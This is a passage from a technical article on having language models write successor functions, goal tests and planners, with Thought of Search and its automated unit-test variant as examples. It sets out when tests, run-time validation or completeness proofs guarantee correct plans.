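The model produced proofs for all 13 domains, at an average cost of $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. Before each search, the planner also checks that the task satisfies the proof's assumptions. It rejected only three of 1,170 test tasks. With five minutes per task, it solved 348, while the conventional planner Scorpion solved 272. The proofs guarantee that any plan found is as short as possible, but not that the search will find one in time.

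### When the model writes the rules of the search

A heuristic is relatively safe because the planner already has the rules of the domain. *Thought of Search*, by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, deals with problems described in ordinary language, which may have no PDDL file. A language model writes two Python functions: a successor function that lists the states reachable in one step, and a goal test that checks whether a state is a goal. A standard search algorithm then uses these functions to search for a plan.

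One of their problems is the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A state is the list of numbers that remain. Faults in the two functions have different effects:

| Fault | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The successor function includes an impossible state | lifting a block while already holding one | an invalid plan |
| The successor function omits a possible state | leaving out division | no plan, although one exists |
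| The goal test accepts a state that isn't a goal | accepting [24, 1] | the plan stops too early |
| The goal test rejects a goal | rejecting [24] | no plan, although one exists |

A search is sound if it returns only correct plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Accepting an impossible step or a false goal can make it unsound, while omitting a possible step or rejecting a true goal can make it incomplete. Even a perfect search algorithm explores only the states that the successor function generates.

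Using GPT-4 and feedback from a person, Katz and colleagues obtained functions that scored 100% on 1,362 instances of the 24 Game, 20 small crosswords, 502 Blocksworld instances and 4,000 logic questions. This took an average of two to four model calls per type of problem. However, the Blocksworld instances had only four or five blocks, and Katz and colleagues point out that a perfect score doesn't prove the functions correct.

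The 24 Game code in their paper has a fault of this kind. Its goal test requires the last number to equal 24 exactly. For the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, the only solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3), which Python calculates as 23.99999999999999 because it rounds 8/3. The goal test rejects this result, so the search reports that there is no solution. In the experiment, the search reported one of the 1,362 instances as unsolvable. The paper doesn't identify that instance, so it isn't clear whether this fault was the cause.

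#### Replacing the person with unit tests

Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replace the human feedback with automatic tests:

1. The goal test must give the right answer for a few known states.
2. A search runs on example instances. It checks that the functions finish within a second, that the successor function doesn't alter its input, and that each step passes a simple plausibility test.
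3. The successor function must produce certain known successors.

In the 24 Game, the plausibility test checks that each step shortens the list by exactly one number. It catches a function that adds 1 and 4 in [1, 1, 4, 6] and returns [6, 5], which should also contain the other 1.

The Blocksworld plausibility test checks that the number of clear blocks equals the number of blocks on the table, since every tower has one top and one bottom. Several models wrote functions that could lift a second block while the hand was full, which made the first block disappear. The test doesn't detect this error because a held block is neither clear nor on the table, so losing it changes neither number.

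The researchers tried five language models on five types of problem, with five runs each. GPT-4o's final functions averaged 100% on four of the problem types and 93% on Sokoban. The functions from Llama 3.1 405B averaged 86% on Blocksworld and 73% on Sokoban, even though they had passed all the tests. Passing the tests therefore shows that the functions handle the chosen examples, but not that they are sound or complete.

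For this reason, Cao and colleagues still validate every solution, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban. This catches invalid plans, but not a wrong report that no plan exists. When a PDDL file is available, a conventional planner is safer because it derives the successors and the goal test directly from the file.

### When a proof is worth its cost

The table compares the methods, assuming that the domain file and initial state are accurate and that the validator and proof checker work correctly.

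| Method | Can a wrong plan be carried out? | Does every valid instance get a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | yes | not guaranteed, but failures are probably rare on similar instances |
| Static checks of the Python code alone | yes | not guaranteed, though some checks rule out crashes or endless loops |
| Run-time validation | no | not guaranteed |
| Validation with a complete fallback planner | no | yes, with unlimited time and memory |
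| Completeness proof for the program that runs | no, if the instance is valid | yes, with unlimited time and memory |

The last two rows offer similar guarantees in theory, but a planning program usually needs far less time than a search. In the tests of model-written heuristics, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 66 of the 90 Blocksworld tasks, the largest of which had 488 blocks, and the best of the six conventional heuristics solved 44. A program that unstacks the towers and rebuilds them doesn't have to search. If it fails on an instance with hundreds of blocks, a fallback may fail too, so it is worth proving in advance that the program is complete.

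A proof is also useful when there is no time for a fallback, for example if a robot needs a plan within seconds. But the completeness theorem doesn't limit how long the program can run, so the user also needs a bound on its running time, or at least timing tests on large instances.

Some users have to promise before deployment that every valid request will get a plan. Tests can't support this promise, and validation reveals a failure only after the request has arrived, so these users need a proof.

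Validation is also weaker when someone starts carrying out a plan before the program has finished it. A monitor can check that each action is applicable, but this doesn't prevent dead ends, such as bob walking past a spanner he will need. If the program is complete and never revises actions already returned, those actions are the beginning of a correct plan. Waiting for the whole plan and then validating it is simpler, where possible.

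Validation is usually enough if the user can wait for a fallback and an occasional failure does little harm. It is also an option when no proof is available, as with the Transport program of Stein and colleagues. Validating each plan is normally worthwhile even with a proof, because it takes little time and can catch faults in the compiler or the conversion from PDDL, and wrong plans for instances the proof doesn't cover.
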